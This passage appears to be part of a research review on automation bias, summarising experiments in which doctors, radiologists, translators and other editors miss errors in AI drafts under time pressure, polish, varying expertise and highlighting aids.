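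In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested people with and without AI help on logic puzzles instead of text. Participants played doctors to sick aliens and chose each alien's medicine by applying a list of rules to its symptoms. Some saw an AI recommendation before they answered. The researchers set in advance how often the AI would recommend the best medicine (60 percent of the time), an acceptable but inferior one (20 percent), or a wrong one (the remaining 20 percent).

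In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half the groups saw timers, including one that recommended spending at most 60 seconds on each puzzle, although participants could take longer. Participants earned half a point for an inferior medicine.

| | No timers | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without AI | 66% | 51% |
| Average score with the recommendation shown first | 77% | 74% |
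| Wrong or inferior recommendations followed | 41% | 59% |
| Seconds per puzzle with the recommendation shown first | 76 | 41 |

Among people who received AI recommendations, those with timers followed significantly more of the bad ones (p = 0.008). But the timers lowered their score by only three points, compared with 15 points for people without AI. Time pressure apparently made people accept more bad advice and also made the advice more useful to them. The increase in usefulness is less certain, since a rough 95 percent interval for the 12-point difference between the two losses runs from −2 to 26 points. It also depends on the quality of the advice. In this experiment, following every recommendation would have earned 70 percent, while hurried people without AI scored 51 percent.

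An earlier experiment with 159 people found a smaller effect of time pressure. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. They followed 56 percent of bad recommendations with timers and 51 percent without (p = 0.13). Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked with a timer kept working quickly after it was gone. This carryover, a risk of crossover designs, could have hidden a larger effect.

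In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants gave their own answer, saw an AI system's verdict and could then change their answer. The verdict was wrong for half of the 24 reviews. For a third of the reviews, participants earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

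Some participants also saw an explanation that ChatGPT had written to justify the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. The time limit made this group significantly worse at resisting wrong verdicts, and also worse at accepting correct verdicts when their own first answer was wrong. They became worse at telling good advice from bad, rather than simply trusting the AI system more.

Fining people 80 cents for each wrong answer didn't make them resist wrong verdicts more often either. People can identify fake reviews of this kind only about 55 percent of the time, and these participants had no source to check. A doctor with access to the patient's record could use extra time or motivation to check it.

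Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who worked in pathology, most with over 15 years' experience. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. Participants followed the AI estimate significantly more closely with the countdown, averaging 0.54 with it and 0.48 without it on a scale from 0 (ignoring the estimate) to 1 (adopting it).

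In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7 percent), a participant who had been right without help followed the AI system and made an error. The researchers defined an error as an estimate on the wrong side of 25 percent, a threshold for DNA sequencing. Nineteen of these cases occurred with the countdown and 19 without it.

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made such errors worse but not more frequent. The estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But with 19 cases in each condition, a rough 95 percent interval runs from errors about 4 points smaller with the countdown to 21 points larger. There is stronger evidence that hurried experts moved closer to the AI estimate, whether it was right or wrong.

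Time pressure can also reduce reliance on AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment in which people answered first, saw the AI recommendation and then had little time to reconsider. They usually relied on the AI less than people with more time. Both results make sense if hurried people choose whatever takes the least work, which could mean keeping their own answer if they have already given one, or keeping the draft if they started with one. The hotel experiment fits this explanation only partly, because its participants answered first but still accepted wrong verdicts more often under time pressure.

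There is even less evidence for text. The professional translators in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020) corrected translations within a fixed time, and the law students had 20 minutes to revise their memos, but everyone in each study had the same limit. No published experiment seems to have given people the same faulty draft and randomly varied the deadline. Time pressure may not be harmful at every level, since the translation paper cites earlier experiments in which it improved translators' mental performance.

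### Fast editors aren't necessarily careless

Even if a tight deadline makes people miss more errors, an editor who chooses to work quickly may still do a good job. Her draft may need little work, she may know the subject well, or she may leave adequate wording alone. For example, one doctor might take two minutes to open the laboratory report, correct the potassium result in a letter and send it, while another spends six minutes making a letter warmer without checking any facts.

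*QE4PE* (2025) compared professional translators who corrected machine translations at different speeds. The improvement in quality showed no clear trend with editing speed. The researchers didn't assign the speeds, so the comparison can't show how hurrying the slow editors would have affected their work.

*Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* compared translators' speed and quality with and without a machine draft. Those working into French produced 934 words an hour with the draft and 585 without it, while those working into Italian produced 495 and 453. Averaged over coherence, cohesion, grammar, style and cultural adequacy, quality ratings were 4.85 with the draft and 4.65 without it for French, and 4.93 and 4.90 for Italian. The French translators worked much faster with no apparent loss of quality, but a translation with a wrong figure in it can still score well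 on all five criteria.

In the puzzle experiment, Swaroop and colleagues report that people who followed more bad recommendations also tended to answer faster. But they give correlations of only −0.04 with timers and −0.02 without, which would mean almost no relationship. Those values don't fit the very small p-values printed beside them, so the paper may have mislabelled another statistic as a correlation. Either way, judging an individual editor's care from her speed would be unwise.

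### Why fluent text could hide errors

People may assume that a sentence is true because it is easy to read, and that a smooth text has already been finished and checked. An editor who stops to fix the grammar of a clumsy sentence may also notice a factual error, such as a wrong dose. If the sentence is smooth, she has no reason to stop and may read past the error, as in the Moses illusion.

Fluency could also help, because an editor who doesn't have to fix the grammar has more attention left for the facts. Similarly, people in the proofreading experiments found more misspellings in passages they already knew. Only experiments can show which effect is larger.

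AI text seems to read easily. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), Czech readers compared pairs of human and AI texts and found the human text more readable in only about 30 percent of the pairs. They also tended to assume that the more readable text was human. People might therefore read a fluent AI draft without the suspicion they have of machine-written text, at least if nobody tells them where it came from.

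People who judged LLM answers in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on surface cues such as length, formality and the number of citations. This is consistent with the idea that fluent wording makes errors easier to miss. But the researchers didn't vary these cues, so they can't show that the same errors would have been easier to spot in a plainer answer.

### Lighter edits to AI-written abstracts

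*Accepted with Minor Revisions* reports a randomised trial of how people edit text written by an AI system or a person. The researchers took 45 computer science papers from 2024 and had GPT-4o write an abstract for each one from excerpts of the paper. They asked 297 people with a background in computer science to improve three abstracts each. Some people received the published abstracts and others received GPT-4o's versions, and the researchers told only some participants which kind they had. No group wrote from scratch, and the researchers did not plant or count factual errors.

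Participants could check the abstract against the excerpts beside it on the screen, but they couldn't copy the text into a chatbot. Each earned $15. The researchers also picked one of each participant's edited abstracts at random and paid another $15 if at least two of three reviewers accepted it.

| Abstract | What editors knew | Characters changed | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Source hidden | 310 | 73.0% |
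| AI-written | Source hidden | 245 | 70.6% |
| Human-written | Source disclosed | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI-written | Source disclosed | 211 | 77.3% |

When the source was hidden, people changed about 63 fewer characters, or roughly ten words, in the AI abstracts than in the human ones. They also rated the AI abstracts as more readable (73 out of 100, against 68) and were more confident that reviewers would accept their edited versions. Once the researchers accounted for readability, the gap in confidence shrank by nearly half and was no longer significant. But people with doctorates changed the AI abstracts more than the human ones.

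Telling people that a person had written the abstract significantly reduced their edits. They also made fewer edits when told that an AI system had written it, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.18). The paper's conclusion that AI abstracts received more extensive edits after disclosure contradicts its own averages. In an interview, one participant described "double-checking because LLMs hallucinate". Participants may have checked more often than the averages suggest, because a check that finds nothing wrong leads to no edit.

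When the source was hidden, reviewers accepted edited AI and human-written abstracts at similar rates. This suggests that the AI abstracts were about as good after less editing, so people may have had fewer errors to correct rather than overlooked errors. But the reviewers judged whether an edited abstract did justice to the research, not how many mistakes it contained.

The acceptance rule also rewards editing for its own sake. Reviewers compared each edited abstract with the published one on a slider, where 50 meant the two were equally good, and only scores above 50 counted as acceptance. Someone who sensibly left a published abstract unchanged should therefore have had it rejected. This may partly explain why abstracts with more edits were more likely to be accepted.

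### When fewer edits do leave more errors

*Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) counts how many natural errors in machine translations remained after editing, so it can relate the retention rate to the amount of editing. It compares two groups, neither of which translated from scratch: professional translators and specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops software for handling language.

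| | NLP specialists | Translators |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the machine translation | 353 | 358 |
| Left unchanged | 68 | 131 |
| Changed but still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Retention rate | 28% | 46% |
| New errors | 33 | 26 |
| Total errors after editing | 131 | 190 |

The NLP specialists changed more of the text than the translators did. They added slightly more errors but removed so many of the machine's that they finished with fewer in total. The groups differed in profession, and the NLP specialists may have known the subject of the texts better, so this doesn't show that the translators would have done better by editing more heavily.

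Readers may also notice errors without correcting them. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021), reviewers checked translations that other people had already corrected, along with some raw machine output. They marked more errors in the raw output (an average of 0.83, compared with 0.51 overall), yet changed it less than some of the corrected translations. Counting only their changes would have made the raw output look better than they thought it was.

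### The same flaws in a polished draft

Atlassian, a workplace software company, ran an experiment that varied how polished a document was while keeping its errors the same. Its researchers wrote a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk and planted two flaws in it. The proposal included a self-help website but no plan for getting employees to use it, and it measured success by visits to the website instead of by the number of requests. Each of the 903 office workers in the study reviewed one of three versions: a rough draft, a version polished by AI, or the polished version labelled as an early draft. They didn't edit the proposal or write one from scratch.

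Reviewers of the polished version were 22 percent less likely to point out the missing plan and 15 percent less likely to point out the bad measure of success. They were also 18 percent less willing to give feedback and 2.5 times as likely to consider the draft highly finalised. Atlassian doesn't publish the detection rates or margins of error, so a fall of 22 percent could mean that 39 percent of reviewers found the flaw instead of 50 percent, or 8 percent instead of 10.

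People spent 62 percent longer on the polished version and read it 31 percent more slowly, so hurrying doesn't explain why they missed more. If reading speed was measured in words per minute, the polished version must have been about 12 percent longer (1.62 × 0.69 ≈ 1.12). The AI polish in this experiment added formatting and replaced plain words with business language, which may have made the proposal harder to read.

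The result therefore gives little support to the idea that people miss errors because a text reads easily. It fits better with the idea that they treat a professional-looking text as finished. Atlassian also reports that labelling the same polished draft as early and explicitly asking for feedback removed almost all of the effect, which fits the same explanation. The published figures show that people became as willing to criticise the polished draft as the rough one, but they don't include how many people found each flaw. The label and the request were also introduced together, so either could have been responsible.

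Some reviewers may have noticed a flaw and kept quiet because they thought it was too late to criticise a colleague's finished proposal. An editor about to send a letter under her own name has less reason to hold back, so polish might affect her less. But it might affect her more if she would have found the error only by stopping to fix a clumsy sentence. The effect of polish on the retention rate is unproven, because no published experiment seems to have counted the errors left after people edited rough and polished drafts with the same planted errors.

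## Do experts keep fewer errors, and which errors survive?

An editor who knows the usual dose of a medicine may notice a wrong one even if the sentence reads smoothly, and she already knows the right figure. Experience with the task helps in other ways. A doctor who has answered thousands of patients' messages knows what a reply should contain and which record to check when she is unsure, even if she has never prescribed the medicine. Familiarity with AI tools may make an editor suspicious of a neat citation or a plausible name, but it doesn't give her the correct one.

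Senior doctors usually have more knowledge and more practice than junior ones. An experiment that records only their years in the job can't show which helped.

Expertise could also add errors. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experts discounted even superior AI advice, while novices followed poor advice without enough scrutiny. An expert who trusts her memory too much might add an error to a correct letter by replacing the draft's up-to-date guidance with what she learned in training.

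### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

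| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the five very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years' experience (RSNA, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 2023), did 26 points better than the inexperienced ones. Although the group was small, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since a rough 95 percent interval for it runs from 13 to 38 points. Moderate experience made little clear difference. The inexperienced radiologists were also more easily swayed by suggestions that made a mammogram look more worrying than it was.

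The radiologists chose a category instead of editing a document, so these figures aren't retention rates for errors in a report. The AI system was also simulated. The researchers supplied the suggestions, which the radiologists believed came from an AI product. Sánchez adds that systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient depended on the readings.

Nobody in the experiment read the mammograms without suggestions, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging mentions. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to classify, and a radiologist who rejected the wrong category could still have chosen another wrong one. The experiment therefore can't show how many of the mistakes came from following the suggestion.

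A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, includes the missing comparison. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm where there was only a harmless variation, such as an artery that splits and rejoins. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false AI findings. The count fell from 18 to 14 of 30 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones.

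Without AI, the most experienced readers were no better than the least experienced at recognising these scans as unremarkable. Their advantage appeared only when the AI was wrong, so it may have come from greater confidence in their own judgment rather than greater knowledge. There were apparently three readers in each group, so this explanation is tentative. If confidence does protect experts from wrong advice, they are likely to reject more correct advice too.

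### Doctors given wrong answers by an LLM

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a planted-error study without a scratch arm mentioned in the opening section, reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

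Physicians given ChatGPT recommendations with planted errors for three of six patients scored an average of 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those given unaltered recommendations. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 8 to 20. The scores cover all six patients, so if the errors did not lower scores on the three patients with sound recommendations, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 percent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was presumably larger.

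The course on AI didn't prevent the harm, but it may have reduced it. Every physician in the trial had taken the course, as had all 72 in a later trial with ChatGPT-5.1, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. To measure the effect of training, researchers would also have to give the same faulty recommendations to untrained physicians.

Learning to distrust AI may have only a limited benefit. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice either from an AI system or, supposedly, from a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Anchoring would predict this result, but people may also trust experts and AI systems about equally.

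Years of using AI could weaken other kinds of expertise too. Sánchez reports on 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to detect adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4 percent of cases during the three months before its introduction and 22.4 percent during the three months after. The study wasn't randomised, so differences in patients or season could explain some of the fall. If writing skills fade in the same way, people will make more errors when they write from scratch (s), and editing will look better by comparison even though editors haven't improved.

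In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after specialist training. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an LLM's answer with its sources and could change their own answer. The LLM's errors occurred naturally. The physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent after they saw the LLM's answers.

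Physicians switched to a wrong answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35 percent) in which their first answer was right and the LLM's was wrong. Choosing the right answer first therefore protected them only partly. Like the oncologists who wrote their own replies first, these physicians had answered before they saw the LLM's answer, so an editor who starts from a draft may be less protected.

The physician made the opposite mistake about as often, keeping her wrong answer in 36 percent of the cases where the LLM was right. Doctors may also have passed over good advice in a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Fifty physicians, half of them using GPT-4, worked on difficult cases. The median scores were 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians using GPT-4 may also have asked it poor questions, and the trial didn't test either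 explanation.

Less experienced doctors may gain the most from AI help, as weaker law students seemed to on some tasks. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, non-specialists chose the right treatment 60 percent of the time without help and 85 percent with LLM support. Junior specialists improved from 67 to 83 percent. Expert specialists had little room to improve, and their gain wasn't significant.

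### Why omissions survive

A false statement gives an editor something to disagree with. If a letter wrongly describes a patient's potassium as normal, the doctor editing it may remember the laboratory's warning. But if the letter leaves out the advice to call after fainting, nothing in the text reminds her of it, so she has to compare the letter with her own idea of what it should contain to notice the omission.

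Extra time helps less with omissions, because checking only covers what is on the page. An editor could check all 20 statements in a letter against the record, find them all true, and still send it without the missing advice.

Someone writing a letter to a patient from scratch has to keep deciding what comes next. After explaining why the tablets cause dizziness, she may ask herself what the patient should do if it gets worse, because the letter is plainly unfinished. An editor starts with a letter that already has a greeting, an explanation and a polite ending. Someone summarising a report works from the report to the summary, so she meets every important point at least once. An editor checking a draft summary works from the draft back to the report, and looks up only the points that the draft already includes.

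The experiments mostly fit this account. Experts in *EduPanel* caught fewer of the AI system's omissions than of its incorrect reports, and the novice describers often left out the baking powder when their draft did. But the describers' numbers were small, and *EduPanel* tested video ratings rather than writing.

Radiologists seem to have a similar problem with cancers that an AI system hasn't marked. In an eye-tracking study, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI. On the cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it, Sánchez reports. They also looked at these cancers less often and for less time when using AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study was small and included an unusually large number of AI errors.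 The comparison with letters is also imperfect, because the cancers were visible on the screen, unlike a sentence missing from a letter.

The break-even condition also applies to omissions. Suppose doctors writing from scratch forget an average of 1.5 of the ten points in a complete reply. If an AI draft lacks one point and editors fail to add it 70 percent of the time, the edited replies lack 0.7 points on average. At that rate, the draft would have to lack more than two points (1.5/0.7 ≈ 2.1) before edited replies omitted more than those written from scratch. A draft can also remind an editor of things she would have forgotten, as the radiology drafts did with small findings on abdominal scans.

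### Wrong words, wrong facts and wrong reasoning

Some errors look odd even to a reader who has no source to check. O'Kane and colleagues mention speech-recognition software that changed the instructed wear time for an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. An orthodontist would probably notice that error, but might not notice a more plausible one, such as "14 hours".

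Human review can remove most errors in notes made by speech recognition. O'Kane and colleagues report that clinically significant errors fell from 63.6 to 7.8 percent after review. If these are shares of notes, about one faulty note in eight remained faulty. The physicians in the patient-message simulation missed about two-thirds of the planted errors. Speech recognition errors may be easier to correct because a misheard word often makes the sentence read wrong, while a sentence with an LLM error usually still makes sense. The two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure of this explanation.

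Wrong advice appears to survive often in real records. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 patient visits at 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024, where an LLM commented on notes that clinicians had written. The study had no planted errors and no group without the LLM. Reviewers found a harmful recommendation in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations (58 percent) appeared in the final notes. Some of those 67 may have matched what the clinician already intended.

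The LLM also hallucinated in 50 visits, mostly by misreading an abbreviation or getting a medicine's name wrong. We can't tell whether clinicians were better at catching wrong names than wrong advice without knowing how many of these errors reached the final notes. The comments also helped clinicians, as reviewers judged that 118 final notes had fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first version.

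Reasoning errors can survive because readers judge the conclusion and pay less attention to the argument. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases to diagnose. Some worked without an LLM, and others received GPT-4's diagnoses with its natural errors left in. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4.

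| What the radiologist received | GPT-4's explanation was right | GPT-4's explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25% | 31% |
| A ranked list of five diagnoses, each with a reason | 63% | 80% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that a wrong explanation affected the radiologists less than a wrong diagnosis did, but the evidence is thin. GPT-4's single diagnosis was wrong in only five of the 20 cases and its first-ranked diagnosis in seven, and the right and wrong explanations came from different cases. The radiologists averaged almost 14 years' experience, but some could have reached the same wrong diagnosis without GPT-4. The experiment also didn't ask them to correct the explanation. In a legal memo, where the argument is part of the finished document, bad reasoning would be an error even if it led to the right conclusion.

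Errors that an editor can find only by checking a source should survive more often, since checking takes effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI system as its output gets harder to verify, and that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often.

Providing sources may not be enough to prevent errors. In the dermatology study, physicians rated whether each source supported the LLM's answer. When the LLM was wrong, physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the LLM, but in only eight of 23 if they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign this impression at random, and a wrong answer may look well supported mainly on hard questions, where physicians are less sure of themselves. Still, a source on the right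 topic can clearly make a wrong claim look checked.

### Do experts gain mainly on errors their knowledge exposes?

Different kinds of expertise should help with different errors. In the invented reply about blood-pressure tablets, one would expect something like this:

| Error in the draft | What would expose it | Who should do best |
|---|---|---|
| A misspelled word | Reading closely | Any careful reader |
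| Ten times the usual dose | Knowing the usual dose | Someone who knows the subject |
| A wrong but believable test result | The laboratory report | Whoever opens the report |
| An invented journal article | Searching for the article | Someone who knows that LLMs invent them |
| No advice about fainting | Knowing what such a reply needs | Someone experienced at the task |

The best support comes from Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study of scientists who questioned an LLM about their own papers. Without a checklist, the scientists noticed incorrect and incomplete answers but tended to overlook subtle hallucinations and faulty citations. They knew the subject about as well as anyone could, but knowing what a paper found isn't enough to spot wrong details in a reference.

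Experts' subject knowledge did help with omissions. When the LLM was asked how researchers had tested a set of microphones before using it, an expert called its answer accurate but incomplete because it left out the main test. An LLM developer judging the same answer also noticed that something important was missing, but only the expert could name the test and explain that most of the lessons for improving the microphones came from it. A developer editing that answer would have known that it needed more, but not what to add.

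The patient-message simulation fits less well, because most of the physicians missed each of the two emergencies even though their medical training should have helped them recognise them.

None of these studies gave experts and novices the same faulty document and counted which types of error each group left in. The mammogram and aneurysm experiments come closest because they compared readers by experience, but every wrong suggestion in them was a false judgment about an image the reader could see. They can't show whether experienced readers would also do better with a wrong patient number or an invented reference.

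The kinds of errors that experts miss affect how much a senior editor is worth. Suppose that experts leave in 30 percent of the errors that can be spotted with subject knowledge and novices leave in 70 percent, while both leave in 60 percent of the errors that can only be found by checking a source. If a draft has equal numbers of each kind, experts leave in 45 percent of all errors and novices 65 percent. If a newer LLM makes fewer errors of the first kind, so that four in five require a source, the same editors would leave in 54 and 62 percent. The expert's lead would fall from 20 percentage points to eight.

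## What helps editors catch more errors?

Choosing a more experienced editor does little about errors that can be found only by checking a source. Researchers have also tested changes to what the editor sees and does, such as highlighting doubtful passages or checking claims with a search engine. Few experiments measured all three things an employer would want to know: how many more errors editors catch with these changes, how much time the changes take and how often they cast doubt on correct text.

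### Highlighting possible errors and omissions

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes a field experiment by MIT and the consulting firm Accenture. Chakraborty (2024), in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*, reports that the participants were 140 Accenture research professionals. They had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles and could consult any source. Everyone received ChatGPT text and the prompts used to generate it, and could use as much of the text as they liked. No group wrote from scratch.

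The researchers highlighted possibly untrue statements in orange. Below the text, they listed in blue anything from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out. They used purple for text that matched the prompt and other sources, and was therefore probably correct. One group saw all three colours, another saw only orange and blue, and a third saw none.

| | No highlighting | Errors and omissions | Errors, omissions and probably correct text |
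|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first summary | – | Not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second summary | – | Not significant | 61% |

The group without highlighting also missed more errors than the other two groups, 31 percent more in the first summary and 10 percent more in the second. The article doesn't give the detection rates. If these are relative differences, highlighting reduced missed errors by about 24 percent (1 − 1/1.31) in the first summary and 9 percent (1 − 1/1.10) in the second.

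Highlighting helped more with omissions, probably because the blue list showed editors the missing material. But the list could include only material from the prompt. If a doctor doesn't mention fainting in the prompt, a tool like this won't flag that the letter lacks advice about it.

Orange and blue marks show an editor where to look, and she can read everything else at her usual speed. Purple marks give her more to interpret and draw her attention to text that probably needs no change. This could explain why editing took significantly longer only with the full highlighting, but the researchers didn't test this.

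Marking only errors and omissions may also have taken more time than the result suggests. If the three groups were equal in size and the standard deviation of people's times was half the average, the experiment would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in time only if the increase was at least 29 percent.

The highlighting was also better than a hospital or law firm could count on. Accenture's tool was hypothetical, and the researchers used both software and human judgment to choose what to highlight. MIT Sloan Management Review doesn't report how many orange passages were true, or how often people removed correct text because it was highlighted. No research paper with the full results seems to have appeared.

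Participants in all three groups gave similar answers when the researchers asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, the MIT researcher Gosline suggests users are overconfident about detecting errors. But the researchers didn't ask participants how many errors they thought they had caught, so the answers are weak evidence of overconfidence.

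### Do unmarked errors get less attention?

An editor may trust the unmarked parts of a text too much. The researchers planted some errors without highlighting them, which could have tested this, but the article doesn't separately report how many of those errors people caught.

Suppose that a tool marks a share m of the errors, and that editors correct marked errors with probability h and unmarked ones with probability u. The retention rate is then

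r = 1 − m·h − (1 − m)·u.

A highlighting tool that marks only 40 percent of the errors can still help editors who correct 40 percent of errors without it. If they correct 80 percent of the marked errors, they leave fewer errors overall as long as they also correct more than about 13 percent of the unmarked ones. The remaining errors could still do more harm if the tool tends to miss the serious ones.

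In *QE4PE*, 24 professional translators corrected machine translations into Dutch or Italian, which included 13 planted critical errors, such as reversed statements and wrong numbers. Nobody translated from scratch. Translators who saw highlights corrected 16 to 20 percent more of the planted errors than those who didn't. But each condition had only three translators per language, or 39 chances to correct a planted error, so the gain may amount to only a few corrections.

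One kind of highlighting marked passages that at least two of three other translators had changed. The paper's figures make it possible to calculate how much of the marked and unmarked text people edited:

| Share of characters changed | Into Dutch | Into Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Marked passages, highlights shown | 26% | 37% |
| Same passages, no highlights shown | 28% | 18% |
| Unmarked text, highlights shown | 6% | 8% |
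| Same text, no highlights shown | 11% | 3% |

Dutch translators who saw highlights edited the marked passages about as much as those without highlights, but edited only about half as much of the remaining text. This fits the concern that highlights lead editors to neglect unmarked text. Italian translators with highlights, however, edited more of both. Each group had three people, so personal habits could explain either pattern, and translators who change less text don't necessarily miss more errors.

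None of the highlighting methods made translators consistently faster. On biomedical texts, two-thirds of the translators were up to twice as slow with highlights as they were without them. On social media posts, two-thirds were up to three times as fast. The researchers suggest that highlights in medical texts led to slow terminology checks, while style problems in social media posts were quick to fix.

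Several translators called the highlights "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Others noticed that the highlighting had missed errors, and went back to checking every sentence. Most said the highlighting hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although translators corrected a higher share of planted errors with it.

In *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (2023), bilingual speakers looked for critical errors in translations but did not correct them. They detected more errors when phrases that differed in meaning between the original and the translation were highlighted, and the improvement was significant for errors of negation, such as a missing "not". Some participants complained of many false alarms and worried that relying on the highlights would make them overlook errors elsewhere.

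### Warnings about the whole draft

A general warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't identify which sentences an editor should check. In the trial with computer science abstracts, telling people that AI had written the text didn't significantly change how much they edited.

Even seeing several mistakes may not make people more careful. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company emissions reports. The researchers had actually written the figures and planted the errors. The first three figures were all wrong for half the participants and all right for the rest. This made no meaningful difference to how accurately people judged the next seven. Participants judged individual figures rather than editing a document.

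People with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures. The researchers had measured these attitudes a week earlier in a separate survey, which only about half the participants had taken. A manager could use such a survey to choose more sceptical editors, but these editors would also question more correct statements. The researchers didn't assign the attitudes, so the result doesn't show that making people more sceptical would help.

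### Checking individual claims

*Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) tested warnings about individual claims. Its text editor, InkSync, warns users when an LLM's suggested edit would add new information, and offers search-engine queries for checking it. In the experiment, 35 people adapted sales emails about travel to Madagascar, Jordan or Malaysia, using edits suggested by GPT-4. The researchers had told GPT-4 to include subtle factual errors in some replies, so about half the suggestions were wrong. The experiment had no group working without an LLM.

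| | Wrong suggestions rejected or later flagged |
|---|---|
| No warnings or search queries | 23.4% |
| Warnings and search queries | 43.5% |
| Warnings and search queries, then an audit | 73% |

In the audit, another participant had five minutes to check the finished email, with every passage from the LLM marked. Auditors flagged errors but didn't correct them, so errors would fall by the full 73 percent only if someone then fixed every one they flagged.

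Everyone worked first without warnings and then with them. By the second email, people had practised the task and may have become suspicious of GPT-4, so the warnings may not explain all of the improvement. Laban and colleagues also don't report how many correct suggestions people rejected.

The checking procedure reduced the average number of wrong suggestions people accepted from 2.3 to 1.7 per email, or by 26 percent. The paper's introduction gives the reduction as 44 percent, but that figure appears to be the share of wrong suggestions that people rejected when they saw warnings.

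People started an average of 2.1 checks per email at 44 seconds each, which took about 92 seconds of the six minutes allowed. Since they accepted 0.6 fewer errors per email, avoiding one error took about two and a half minutes of checking. It would take longer with a better LLM, because more checks would find nothing wrong. If one suggestion in ten were wrong instead of one in two, and people checked the same share of suggestions equally well, avoiding one error would take about 13 minutes. That could still be worthwhile to catch a wrong dose in a letter, but hardly to catch a mistake in a museum's opening hours.

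Limiting what the LLM does might also prevent errors. In an earlier experiment with naturally occurring errors, Laban and colleagues found major factual errors in 14.8 percent of emails edited with a chat tool, compared with 6 percent of those edited by hand or with a tool that marked specific kinds of problems, such as typos. The chat tool also contributed more content, so there were more claims that could be wrong.

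### Confidence signals and links to sources

Signals of the LLM's confidence can also direct people to doubtful claims. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), almost half the people using an LLM-based search tool made the wrong decision on a task that was hard for the LLM. In a second experiment, displaying confidence signals reduced this overreliance. The researchers acknowledge that accurate signals are difficult to generate automatically. A signal that shows high confidence in an invented citation could make the citation seem more reliable.

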